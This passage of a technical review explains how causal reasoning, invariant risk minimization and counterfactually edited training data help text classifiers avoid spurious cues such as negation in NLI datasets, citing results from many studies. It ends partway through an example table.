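# Causal structure in text representations and neural networks for robustness under distribution shift

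## Why text models fail on new data, and what a causal assumption adds

A text classifier assigns a label, such as a sentiment, a topic or a diagnosis, to a piece of writing. It learns from labelled examples which features of the wording correlate with the label. Some of these correlations hold wherever people use the language. Others hold only in the training data, and they lead the model to make mistakes on text from elsewhere. Research on causal structure in text models tries to separate the two by asking how the data came about, and therefore which properties of a text have a real connection to the label and which only happen to occur with it.

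The best-documented failure is in natural language inference. The model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in the two standard training sets, SNLI and MultiNLI. For each premise, a worker wrote one hypothesis that was definitely true, one that was possibly true and one that was definitely not true. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that workers took shortcuts and often wrote the untrue hypothesis by adding a negation. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock, one worker wrote that a woman "is not taking money for any of her sticks".

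The habit had a large effect on the data. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, prepared a version of MultiNLI that flags every hypothesis containing *nobody*, *no*, *never* or *nothing*. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports 14,671 such hypotheses among the 206,175 in that version's training set. Of these, 11,158 (76%) are contradictions, compared with 30% of the remaining hypotheses. In SNLI, *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019) reports that 58.4% of negated examples are contradictions, but some phrases appear only in contradictions. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, found this for "nobody is", which occurs 1,784 times.

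Negation is one of several clues that together let a classifier do well without reading the premise, even though the correct label depends on how the two sentences relate. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple word-counting classifier on hypotheses alone. It got 67% right on SNLI and about 53% on MultiNLI, where always guessing the most common label gets 34 to 35%. They then split the test data into easy examples, which this classifier got right, and hard examples, which it got wrong, and retrained three strong models that read both sentences. The best model scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. Some of that gap may arise because the hard examples are also harder for other reasons, but a difference of about 20 points is difficult to explain if the models were ignoring the clues.

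The association between negation and contradiction also depends on how people collect the data. *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2018) describes inference examples made from questions and answers about films. No workers were asked to write contradictions, and negation words do not stand out among the non-entailments. If a model has learned that negation means contradiction, that rule would be useless on such data.

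### Ordinary training and distribution shift

Most classifiers in this field have two parts. An encoder turns the text into an embedding, which is a vector of numbers, and a small final layer turns the embedding into a label. The encoder is usually pretrained on a large corpus, for example by learning to fill in missing words, as the widely used BERT and RoBERTa were. Fine-tuning then continues the training on labelled examples for one task.

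Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), chooses the parameters θ that make the average error on the pooled training data as small as possible:

minimize over θ: (1/N) Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

Here f_θ is the model, x_i and y_i are the text and label of example i, N is the number of examples, and ℓ measures the error on one example. The formula does not distinguish features that bear on the label from features that happen to accompany it, so training encourages the model to use any feature that lowers the average error. This is sensible when new data resemble the training data, but not under distribution shift, which is a difference between the training data and the data the model is later used on. A spurious feature is a property of the input that predicts the label in training through an association that can change or vanish in other data.

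Training data often come from several environments, meaning sources or collection conditions with their own distributions, such as a particular website, genre or hospital. Researchers commonly shuffle these data together, but Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) argue in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that shuffling destroys the information that would reveal which associations hold across environments. Domain generalization is the problem of learning from some environments and predicting in one that the model has never seen. Sheth, Moraffah and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Generalization*, distinguish it from domain adaptation, where the model may first adjust to a sample from the new environment.

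### How a spurious feature comes to predict a label

A causal graph is a diagram of variables in which an arrow from A to B means that A directly influences B. Setting A to a new value can change B, but setting B does not change A. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the distribution of Y when someone sets X to x, while P(Y | X = x) is the distribution of Y among cases where X happened to equal x.

A word can predict a review's sentiment without affecting it. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) gives the example "the pizza was amazing." If reviewers like pizza, both *pizza* and *amazing* predict a positive label. But replacing *pizza* with *movie* leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing *amazing* with *greasy* makes it negative. Correlations alone don't reveal this difference, and Eisenstein concludes that identifying the harmful correlations requires knowledge of the subject.

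**The label produces the feature.** In the negation example, the worker had the instruction "definitely not true" before writing, so the negation was one effect of the label. Workers with other habits would have written different wording for the same label.

A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them associated even though neither affects the other. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith et al., 2021) describes a classifier that predicts a diagnosis from patient records pooled across hospitals. One hospital may see more of the condition because of its specialty, and its staff may begin every record with the same boilerplate. The boilerplate then predicts the diagnosis in the pooled data, but it can't distinguish between patients within that hospital and is probably useless at a new one.

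**Selection links the two variables.** The chance that an example enters the dataset depends on both. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) imagine a collection of reviews restricted to films with at least 100 reviews. Most romantic comedies reach that number, but only excellent horror films do. Horror is therefore associated with high ratings in the collection, even if genre and quality are unrelated among films in general, and any word typical of horror reviews predicts a high rating.

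Several of these can operate at once. Negation, for example, has both a genuine and a spurious connection to the label. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) compare it with a director's name in a film review, using the probability of necessity (how likely the label is to change if the feature changes) and the probability of sufficiency (how likely adding the feature is to produce the label). A director's name scores low on both, so a model should ignore it. Negation scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency. If the premise is that a sum will grow and the hypothesis is that it "will not grow", deleting *not* removes the contradiction. A model that ignored negation would misread such sentences, but it should not treat negation alone as enough to establish a contradiction.

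Models also don't learn every association in their data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) used a language model to edit a suspect pattern out of a sentence pair while keeping the logical relation, then measured whether the classifier's prediction changed. Of ten patterns associated with labels in MultiNLI, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. One pattern, *always* or *every* in the premise with *never* or *no* in the hypothesis, raised the odds of its associated label tenfold in the data, but the test found no reliance on it in either model. The edits are imperfect interventions because rewriting a sentence changes more than the target pattern, but they measure the model's behaviour rather than only correlations in the dataset.

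### Causal and anti-causal prediction

The causal direction between text and label also matters. Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, treat the text as the cause if it existed first and someone produced the label from it. Predicting how many "helpful" votes a product review will get is causal, because visitors read the review and then vote. Predicting a film review's star rating from its text is anti-causal, because the reviewer's opinion came first and shaped the text. Veitch and colleagues use both examples. Each task maps a review to a number, and ordinary training treats them identically.

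Causal and anti-causal prediction differ in what is likely to stay fixed when the data changes. Jin and colleagues start from the principle that the process generating a cause and the process turning that cause into an effect can change separately. In causal prediction, where the text causes the label, a new mix of reviews should not change how voters judge a given review, so P(label | text) stays the same. In anti-causal prediction, where the label causes the text, P(text | label) stays the same, but P(label | text) changes whenever the mix of labels changes.

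The MultiNLI counts show how much the probability of a label given a word can change when label frequencies change. Workers used one of the four negation words in 16.3% of contradictions, 2.2% of entailments and 2.9% of neutral hypotheses. With the three labels about equally common, a negated hypothesis is a contradiction 76% of the time. If the workers' habits stayed the same but contradictions made up only 10% of the data, with the other labels at 45% each, Bayes' rule gives 41%, so predicting contradiction from negation would be wrong more often than right.

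Jin and colleagues also looked for this asymmetry in the literature. They expected domain adaptation to work better on causal tasks, and the results of about 30 published studies were consistent with that. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the tasks differ in many other ways.

The causal direction between text and label is not always clear. Eisenstein calls the distinction "somewhat vexed" because a writer may have had the label in mind, but an annotator has to read the text to determine it. Jin and colleagues give the example of classifying a writer's intent, which is anti-causal if the writer states the intent before writing and causal if other people annotate it afterwards. The negation example can also be read both ways. The workers started from the label and wrote text to fit it, but Joshi and colleagues draw their arrows from the words to the label because the words determine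 which label is correct. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) recommends that people who collect language data record the direction at the time, which would save later users from having to guess it.

### A three-variable example

Arjovsky and colleagues use a small numerical model to show what goes wrong. It has the graph X1 → Y → X2, and the task is to predict Y:

- X1 = random noise with variance σ²
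- Y = X1 + random noise with variance σ²
- X2 = Y + random noise with variance 1

Suppose Y is the number of helpful votes on a review, X1 is the informativeness of its text, and X2 is a popularity score that the website displays beside the review after the votes are counted. Each variable is measured as a deviation from its average. The training data come from two environments, with σ² = 10 and σ² = 20.

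Least-squares regression on X1 alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both environments, but regression on X1 and X2 together gives coefficients that change with the environment. X1 estimates Y with error variance σ², X2 estimates Y with error variance 1, and the best combination weights each estimate by the inverse of its error variance. The coefficients are therefore 1/(σ²+1) for X1 and σ²/(σ²+1) for X2. They are about 0.09 and 0.91 at σ² = 10, and about 0.05 and 0.95 at σ² = 20. Pooling equal amounts of data from the two environments, as ordinary training does, gives about 0.06 and 0.94. In all three cases, nearly all the weight falls on X2, which has no influence on Y.

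Using X2 along with X1 is the right choice as long as the data distribution stays the same. At σ² = 10, the regression on both variables has a mean squared error of 0.91, compared with 10 for the regression on X1 alone.

Then someone sets X2 from outside, perhaps by moving the model to a website that prints the same score next to every review. Arjovsky and colleagues consider the extreme case X2 = 1,000,000. The table adds milder cases, with both regressions fitted at σ² = 10.

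| At prediction time | Error using X1 alone | Error using X1 and X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 10 | 0.91 |
| X2 stuck at 0 | 10 | 18.3 |
| X2 stuck at 10 | 10 | 100.9 |
| X2 stuck at 1,000,000 | 10 | about 826 billion |

The expected squared error of the regression on X1 never exceeds 10 under interventions on X2, because these do not affect Y. Whether this regression predicts better overall than the one on both variables depends on how often the intervention happens and what value it gives X2. If it sets X2 to 10, the two have equal error when it happens in one case out of eleven. If it sets X2 to 0, it must happen in more than half of all cases for the regression on X1 to do better. If only σ² changes and the scoring system stays intact, the regression on X1 does better only when σ² falls below about 0.83.

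Arjovsky and colleagues judge a predictor by its largest error over all possible environments, including those that set X2 to arbitrary values. By that standard the regression on X1 is best, because every rule that puts weight on X2 has an unbounded error. Someone who expects only mild shifts could reasonably choose a different rule. Stability alone isn't enough, since a rule that ignores both variables and always predicts the average is perfectly stable but nearly useless. The regression example motivates their method, invariant risk minimization, which searches for a representation on which the same final layer is best in every training environment.

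### Why text is harder than a table

In the example, anyone who knows the graph can delete the X2 column, but text has no such column. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) note in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* that most work on causality starts with the causal variables already given, and they name discovering these variables from low-level observations as a central problem. *Deep Causal Learning* (2022) classes the words of a text, like the pixels of an image, as low-level observations. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) expresses this as X = g(S), where an unknown function g turns a few hidden variables S, such as topic or tone, into a long list of observed values X.

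Suppose the analyst in the three-variable example sees only the sum and difference of X1 and X2. Both columns then contain the spurious variable, X2, so deleting one column doesn't remove it. To recover X1, the analyst has to find the right combination of the columns, which is half their sum. An embedding poses the same problem, but it has hundreds of dimensions, the mixing may not be linear, and no dimension is labeled "genre" or "hospital".

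Interventions are also harder to define. Feder and colleagues ask what it would mean to turn a book review into a restaurant review while leaving everything else the same. Changing American to British English turns *colors* into *colours*, but whether it should turn *congress* into *parliament* depends on whether we assume that place influences a text's topic or only its spelling. Veitch and colleagues avoid listing every hidden variable by dividing the text abstractly, according to which parts the irrelevant property influences and which parts influence the label. They then require counterfactual invariance, meaning that the model's output should not change when the irrelevant property does.

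### Measuring accuracy

In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on new data drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on data drawn from a different distribution, and it depends heavily on which one the experimenter picks. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on MultiNLI and tested it on non-entailments whose hypotheses share most or all of their words with the premise, which can lead a model to wrongly answer "entailment". It got 93.6% of such examples right on MultiNLI and 56.2% on HANS, a test set built to test for this error. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, so part of the drop comes from unfamiliar grammar rather than reliance on shared words.

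Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among groups defined by combinations of label and spurious feature. For MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues form six groups from three labels, each with and without a negation word. After ordinary training, their BERT model scored 82.5% on average and 65.7% on its worst group. It had fitted at least 99.9% of the training examples in every group, so the low worst-group score reflected poor generalization to new examples. Worst-group accuracy also measures robustness to changes in the groups' proportions. Accuracy on any mixture of the six groups is a weighted average of their accuracies, so changing only the proportions cannot push the model below 65.7%.

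Average accuracy hides this almost completely. Entailments and neutral examples with a negation word make up 1.7% of the training set, so a model that got all of them wrong would lose less than two percentage points of accuracy on data with the same proportions. According to *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), the worst group for standard models tends to be the neutral examples with negation. *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives an example from this group, with the premise "that's not too bad" and the hypothesis "it's better than nothing". Its example of a contradiction *without* negation has a hypothesis saying that residents "can't go anywhere else". The groups are defined by a list of four words that doesn't include *can't*, so they only approximate the presence or absence of negation.

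## Training on minimally edited texts whose label changes

One way to build a causal assumption into a text classifier is to change its training data. Editors revise each training text just enough to change its label, and the model trains on both the originals and the revisions. Researchers call the combined dataset counterfactually augmented data because each revision approximates how the original would have read with a different label.

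Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) proposed the method for film reviews and natural language inference in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They define a feature's association with a label as spurious if intervening on the feature would not change whether the label applies. No tool can separate a review into its features and change just one, but a person can be told to make a negative review positive without unnecessary changes. The method therefore relies on the editor's understanding of the language instead of a causal graph.

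Combining the original texts with their edited versions balances the words that editors leave in place across the labels. Suppose *horror* appears in 100 negative reviews and 40 positive ones. If every review gets one rewrite with the opposite label and editors neither add nor remove the word, the combined data has 140 negative and 140 positive reviews containing *horror*, so the word no longer predicts the label on its own. This works even if nobody suspected *horror* in advance. However, words that editors insert can still correlate with the label.

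Kaushik and colleagues sampled 2,500 film reviews from IMDb, after excluding the longest 20%, and had two crowd workers revise each one. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to one of the wildest, and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. After quality checks, 2,440 pairs remained, 1,707 of them for training. For natural language inference, they sampled 2,500 sentence pairs from SNLI. For each of the two labels a pair didn't have, workers wrote one new hypothesis for the original premise and one new premise for the original hypothesis, making four revisions per pair. Three other workers checked each revision, and about 9% of the data was discarded, leaving roughly 1,670 originals and 6,660 revisions for training. The whole collection cost $10,778.

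The edits worked well for sentiment classification. A linear classifier trained on the 1,707 original reviews scored 80.0% on original test reviews and 51.0%, about chance, on revised ones. Adding the revised reviews to the training set raised these scores to 83.7% and 87.3%. Some of this improvement could come from doubling the training data, so Kaushik and colleagues also trained models on 3,400 original reviews. Compared with BERT trained on that larger set of originals, BERT trained on both original and revised reviews scored 1.7 points lower on original test reviews (88.5% against 90.2%) and 9 points higher on revised ones (95.1% against 86.1%).

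Further tests used text from other websites, which is closer to the distribution shift a user would meet. BERT trained with revisions scored 85.1% on Amazon reviews, 82.9% on Twitter posts and 89.4% on Yelp reviews, compared with 80.0%, 79.3% and 85.3% when trained on the same amount of original data. Across five models and three websites, training with revisions gave the higher score in 14 of 15 comparisons.

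For inference, the results depended on which sentence the workers had revised. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Original pairs | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 originals | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 8,300 originals | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 1,670 originals and all revisions (8,300) | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| 500,000 originals | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

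Adding all the revisions to the training data raised accuracy on revised premises from 39.7% to 64.6%. About 5 points of that gain came from having more data and the other 20 from the edits. Training on the full, unedited SNLI training set still gave lower accuracy than adding the revisions. On revised hypotheses, adding the revisions gave only 3.5 points more than adding the same amount of unedited data, and training on the full SNLI set gave higher accuracy than either.

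Revised premises are a hard test for a model that relies on clues in the hypothesis, because the same hypothesis appears with three different premises, each with a different label. Training on such sets discourages reliance on those clues. A classifier given only the hypotheses scored 60.2% on original pairs after training on 8,300 originals, and 44.0% after training on the combined data. But the revised test pairs come from the same editing process as the revised training pairs, so we can't infer from a high score on them how the model will do on inference examples from elsewhere.

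### A linear model of incomplete edits

Several different edits could flip the label of most texts, but an editor needs to make only one. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) gives the example of a premise about a lady whose two children are eating a pizza, with the hypothesis that the two children are eating something. Changing either *eating* to *drinking* or *two* to *three* produces a contradiction. If every editor changes the verb, the number stays the same under both labels, so the cancellation removes it along with the features that really are spurious.

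Joshi and He turn this into a small model. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and it produces two groups of features:

- robust features x_r, with mean yμ_r, whose relation to the label never changes
- spurious features x_s, with mean yμ_s, whose relation to the label can change in new data

Every feature has variance 1 around its mean, and μ_r and μ_s both have length 1. The model predicts y with a weighted sum w·x, fitted by least squares on unlimited data.

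Without edits, robust and spurious features both correlate with the label, so training does not distinguish them. The fitted weights are μ_r/3 for the robust features and μ_s/3 for the spurious ones, and half of the prediction comes from the spurious features.

If editors change every robust feature, the best edit shifts x_r by −2yμ_r, which moves the example to the centre of the opposite class, and leaves x_s unchanged. Every value of x_s then occurs equally often with both labels, so least squares gives x_s a weight of zero. The weights on x_r become μ_r/2, the same as in a regression on the robust features alone. Joshi and He call this the invariant predictor. Training on the edited data recovers it without any information about which features are spurious.

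This result fails when edits are incomplete. The robust features then divide into x_r1, which editors change, and x_r2, which they don't. In the combined data, x_r2, like x_s, occurs equally often with both labels, so it also gets a weight of zero. Only x_r1 keeps a nonzero weight, μ_r1/(1+a), where a is the squared length of μ_r1. A small a means the editors changed features that carry little of the information about the label.

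Joshi and He compare the models on test data in which the spurious features are pure noise, measuring the mean squared difference between each model's output and the invariant predictor's. This error is 1/6 for the model trained without edits and (1−a)/(2(1+a)) for the model trained with incomplete edits, so the incomplete edits increase the error when a is below 0.5. Joshi and He report a threshold of about 0.767 instead, because their proof omits the correlation between edited and unedited robust features, which exists because both follow the label. *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) analyses nearly the same setup using the angle between each classifier and the ideal one, and its formula also gives 0.5 for these values.

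One example has two robust features, x1 with mean 0.5y and x2 with mean 0.866y, and one spurious feature, x_s, with mean y. Since 0.5² + 0.866² ≈ 1, μ_r has length 1 as required. The last column shows how often the sign of the prediction matches the label when x_s is noise.

| Training data | Weight on x1 | Weight on x2 | Weight on x_s | Error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.167 | 76.0% |
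| Edits to x1 and x2 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 | 84.1% |
| Edits to x1 only (a = 0.25) | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.300 | 69.1% |
| Edits to x2 only (a = 0.75) | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.071 | 80.7% |

The model does worse than with no edits if editors change only the weaker feature, and better if they change only the stronger one. The comparison also depends on how severe the shift is. If the spurious association reverses in the new data instead of disappearing, so that x_s has mean −y, the model trained without edits falls to 50%. The models trained on edits keep their earlier scores, so even editing x1 alone helps.

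### Narrow edits in real data

To see whether real edits behave this way, Joshi and He sorted the workers' edits by type, such as inserting words, replacing single words, replacing phrases or changing a negation. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 700 SNLI examples together with 700 edits of one type, and compared it with RoBERTa fine-tuned on 1,400 unedited SNLI examples. They then tested each model on edits of every type.

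Training on insertions gave 79.3% accuracy on other insertions, compared with 74.9% for training on unedited data. On negation edits, it gave 55.0%, compared with 69.3%. The negation test set has only 80 examples, but training on insertions also gave lower accuracy than unedited data on the larger test sets: 67.8% against 75.2% on replaced words, and 70.5% against 76.8% on replaced phrases.

The harm was less general in Joshi and He's other experiments. When they repeated the experiment with five different samples of the data, training on insertions still did worse on negation edits than training on unedited data (57.8% against 66.8%). But training on word replacements, which in the first run had done worse than unedited data on every edit type except its own, now did better on all six. When they used 7,000 training examples, of which only 10% were edits, both models scored 77.3% on negation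 edits. So narrow edits seem to do most damage when they make up a large part of a small training set.

Training on more types of edit helps, as the linear model predicts. When Joshi and He held the training set at 1,400 examples and added one type of edit at a time, accuracy on MultiNLI rose. Collecting more edits helped less. Edited data gave higher accuracy on MultiNLI than unedited data only up to about 2,000 training examples, presumably because new examples add new features while new edits mostly repeat the old ones. A better encoder also reduced the benefit. With BERT, accuracy on MultiNLI was 60.2% for edited data and 59.7% for unedited data, but with RoBERTa the figures were 70.0% and 73.8%.

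Edits can also strengthen the associations they are meant to remove. Most SNLI hypotheses with a negation word were already contradictions, and Joshi and He found that including the edits raised that share. Cancellation can't prevent this, because when a worker inserts *not* to create a contradiction, the paired text with a different label doesn't contain it. On MultiNLI examples that contain a negation word but are not contradictions, accuracy was 63.3% after training on unedited data and 55.7% after training on edited data. The edits also increased the share of entailments among pairs whose sentences have most words in common.

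This is compatible with the fall in hypothesis-only accuracy that Kaushik and colleagues found. Revising the premise makes the original hypotheses as a whole less informative about the label, while revising the hypothesis can make a particular word more informative.

### Edited data against the same amount of new data

Kaushik and colleagues' workers took about four minutes to revise each sentence, time they could have spent writing new examples. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) therefore compares the 8,300 original and revised inference examples with five random samples of 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa 20 times in each condition and tested it on MultiNLI, whose premises come from ten sources of text.

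Training on the edited data worked no better than training on ordinary data, but it did beat training on the 1,670 originals alone, so the edits had some value as extra examples. On most of the special test sets that Huang and colleagues tried, models trained on edited and ordinary data also performed about equally. The exception was a set that adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which introduces a strong negation word without changing the correct label. On this set, the model trained on edited data did worse than the model trained on the originals alone, despite having five times as many training examples.

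Minimal edits repeat most of the original wording, which Huang and colleagues suggest limits their value. The 8,300 ordinary examples contain 60,200 distinct four-word sequences, while the edited set contains 42,500. They see no obvious reason to collect edits for training if an edit costs as much as a new example, but they still recommend edits for building harder tests.

Edits helped sentiment classifiers on text from other websites but did nothing for inference. Fan and colleagues suggest that this is because a review's sentiment depends on relatively few features, most of which editors will eventually change, whereas the relation between two sentences can depend on almost any word in them. In the linear model, *a* would then be high for sentiment and low for inference. This explanation is plausible and fits the results, but nobody has measured *a* for real text. It implies that more varied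 edits should help.

### Edits written by language models

Human editors are expensive and tend to repeat the same few changes. Several groups have used language models to write the edits, usually aiming for more variety.

A language model given only a simple instruction tends to repeat certain kinds of edit, such as adding "not". When Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022), in *CORE*, asked GPT-3 to reverse a hypothesis stating that someone's taxes are $135, it wrote that they are *not* $135. To get other kinds of edit, *CORE* first trains a retriever on human-written edits to find passages whose meaning contrasts with the original text. It then gives GPT-3 the main words from those passages to use in the edit. For the tax example, the retriever found a sentence about a sister who spent over $2,000 on a computer, and GPT-3 wrote that the taxes are "probably over $135". Among edits to MultiNLI,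 this procedure reduced the number of negations from 1,400 to 691.

Dixit and colleagues then trained the encoder DeBERTa on MultiNLI plus about 9,500 of these edits, and compared this with adding the same number of other examples. They tested the models on HANS, a dataset built to catch models that rely on words shared by the premise and hypothesis.

| Added to MultiNLI | Accuracy on HANS |
|---|---|
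| Nothing | 68.2% |
| GPT-3 edits without retrieval | 64.4% |
| New examples from WaNLI, made with human supervision | 70.9% |
| CORE edits | 72.6% |

The gain over adding the same number of new examples is 1.7 points, and the plain GPT-3 edits made results worse. On SNLI, the WaNLI examples did slightly better than CORE (84.9% against 84.3%). For sentiment, Dixit and colleagues added 1,700 edits to the IMDb reviews. On SST-2, a set of short film reviews, CORE edits gave 90.8%, human edits 88.2% and no additions 84.6%. Adding 1,700 Amazon film reviews gave 73.2%. CORE's lead of nearly 18 points over the Amazon reviews is not very informative, because adding those reviews was much worse than adding nothing.

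*NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) does not require edits to be minimal. It extracts a review's main concepts, such as *film* or *source material*, and has a language model trained only on text of the opposite sentiment write a new sentence that contains them. A RoBERTa classifier trained with 2,203 of these sentences scored 91.9% on Amazon reviews. The same number of human edits also gave 91.9%, two earlier automatic methods that swap or delete sentiment words gave 90.0% and 91.0%, and training without edits gave 90.4%. On Twitter posts, human edits gave 80.3% and *NeuroCounterfactuals* 78.7%. The paper did not test the same number of new unedited sentences, so its results compare ways of editing but do not show that editing works better than collecting more ordinary data.

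They also tested how closely the edits need to resemble the originals. Sentences that the model wrote without having to include any of the original concepts helped less. The best results came from edits that departed further from the original than a human's minimal change but were still recognisably about the same thing.

Both studies contain a result that fits poorly with the causal explanation. Dixit and colleagues read 100 of their edits for each task and judged about 40% of the labels wrong. Howard and colleagues found that only about half of a sample of 50 edits changed the sentiment. An edit that carries the flipped label without flipping the meaning teaches the model that an irrelevant change matters. If the edits help anyway, some of the benefit may come from varied wording rather than from isolating the causes of the label. Dixit and colleagues attribute the benefit to diversity.

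Filtering can remove some of these errors. *AutoCAD* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) uses a classifier's gradients to find the words that most affect its prediction, replaces them with the language model T5 to suit a new label, and discards any result that the classifier does not assign that label. Wen and colleagues report improvements on shifted test sets comparable to those from human edits. However, the same classifier determines both what to change and what to keep, so artifacts it learned from the original data can affect both choices. The words it picked overlapped only partly with those that people marked as important (an F1 score of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement).

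For question answering, Sachdeva, Tutek and Gurevych (2023), in *CATFOOD*, moved further from minimal editing. For each question in SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, they retrieved a different passage and had a language model write a new question and answer for it. They trained RoBERTa on SQuAD plus these new examples and tested it on six other datasets. Examples from the best generator raised the share of exactly correct answers by 4.2 points on average, compared with 2.9 for an earlier method that stays closer to the original question. Gains ranged from close to zero on questions about news articles to about 9 points on one dataset of trivia questions.

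Sachdeva and colleagues attribute the improvement to diversity, but their results are mixed. Two of their generators produced almost equally diverse questions, yet one improved performance by 4.1 points and the other by 3.0. The baseline also had no additional data, whereas the generators supplied roughly 50,000 to 70,000 usable pairs. Some of the gain may come from training on more questions about more passages.

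### Training objectives that use the pairs

Ordinary training on edited data treats an original and its edit as two unrelated examples. Fan and colleagues add two terms to the loss that make use of the pairing:

L = L_P + α·L_IRM + β·L_OCD

L_P is the usual prediction error. L_IRM treats the originals and the edits as two environments and applies the penalty from invariant risk minimization, which favours features that predict the label equally well in both. The linear model motivates using both sets. A model trained only on originals uses spurious features, and one trained only on edits fails to use the robust features that nobody changed, so each set can correct the other.

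L_OCD is a penalty computed on each pair of original and edited texts. A classifier's final layer uses only the part of an embedding that lies along certain directions. Fan and colleagues separate this part from the part orthogonal to it, which has no effect on the prediction, and penalize the squared distance between the orthogonal parts of the original and the edit. The two texts should differ only in what determines the label, so the rest of their embeddings should match. Unlike other invariance penalties, L_OCD requires an edited counterpart for every example.

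The natural baseline is ordinary training on the same edited data. With the human-written edits, the extra terms raised RoBERTa's average accuracy on three other review datasets from 91.6% to 93.0%, and its accuracy on MultiNLI from 71.0% to 72.7%. The largest gain, from 81.6% to 87.5%, came with a set of automatically generated sentiment edits. But RoBERTa trained on the original reviews alone had scored 90.3%, so the new objective recovered only part of the accuracy lost by adding these edits.

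Gains of one or two points also depend on the baseline run. *Improving the Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capability of Language Models* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a shorter version of the same study, reports the same 90.1% for BERT with the new objective on human-edited reviews. Ordinary training scores 89.0% in the shorter version and 88.4% in the longer one, so the improvement is 1.1 or 1.7 points.

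*SALAD* (2025) combines model-written edits with contrastive training, which pulls the embeddings of some texts together and pushes others apart. Here, training pushes the original text away from the edited text, whose label has flipped. *SALAD* first finds which parts of speech most affect a classifier's accuracy, then tells the language model to change words of those kinds. For natural language inference, it uses only edits between entailment and contradiction and leaves out the neutral label.

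### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly assumes that a language model will write the edits, and focuses on which edits are worth training on. Román Jaimes allows the model to rewrite only the premise. This keeps the premise edits that broke the hypothesis-only shortcut in Kaushik and colleagues' procedure, and drops the hypothesis edits, which let editors add new negations to hypotheses.

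*Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) extends the method beyond English and uses human-written edits as the out-of-distribution test. On SIB-200, a topic classification dataset, adding model-written edits generally improved robustness in all the languages tested. For inference, training on edits in several languages worked noticeably better than training on English edits alone, especially for Arabic, Hindi and Swahili.

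Whether the edits help still depends on their quality. In *Macro* (2026), the language model Gemma 3 learns to write better edits from examples of preferred and rejected ones. Adding its edits to the training data improved accuracy on both classification datasets tested, while adding edits made by prompting the model directly lowered accuracy by 0.8% and 2.2%. These results are from the original, in-distribution test sets, so they show that poor edits can reduce accuracy even without a distribution shift, but they don't measure how much good edits protect against one.

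Nearly all of the evidence on this method comes from fairly small encoders such as BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. Joshi and He's comparison of BERT with RoBERTa suggests that a model with better pretraining gains less from edits, but it covers only two older models. *COFFEQA* (2026), which uses counterfactual examples for few-shot training of question-answering models, notes that fine-tuning large language models on such data has received little attention.

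## Weighting words and embedding dimensions by their causal effect on the label

Editing a text shows directly how a change in wording affects the label, but someone has to write the edits. Other methods leave the texts alone and estimate from existing data what a change would have done. They treat a word the way a clinical trial treats a drug. Sentences containing *excellent* form the treated group, sentences without it form the control group, and the rest of the sentence plays the part of the patient's age and health. A classifier can then rely on words with a large estimated effect on the label and ignore words that merely accompany it. ("Causal embeddings" has also meant word vectors that encode pairs of causes and effects, such as *virus* and *fever*, which is a different aim.)

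Let Y(1) be the label a sentence would have with a given word, and Y(0) the label it would have without it. The word's average treatment effect is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) across sentences. We observe only one of these labels for each real sentence, so the methods differ mainly in how they estimate the other.

### A sentiment word and a film title

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 reviews of *Casablanca* and 1,000 reviews of other films. The title *Casablanca* appears in 80% of the first group and in 10% of the second, where reviewers mention it as a comparison. The word *wonderful* appears in 60% of the first group and 10% of the second. Within each group, the two words occur independently. Annotators call a review positive 90% of the time if it contains *wonderful* and 30% of the time if it doesn't, whichever film it is about.

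| Word | Positive with it | Positive without it | Difference | Difference among reviews of the same film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *wonderful* | 90% | 30% | 60 points | 60 points |
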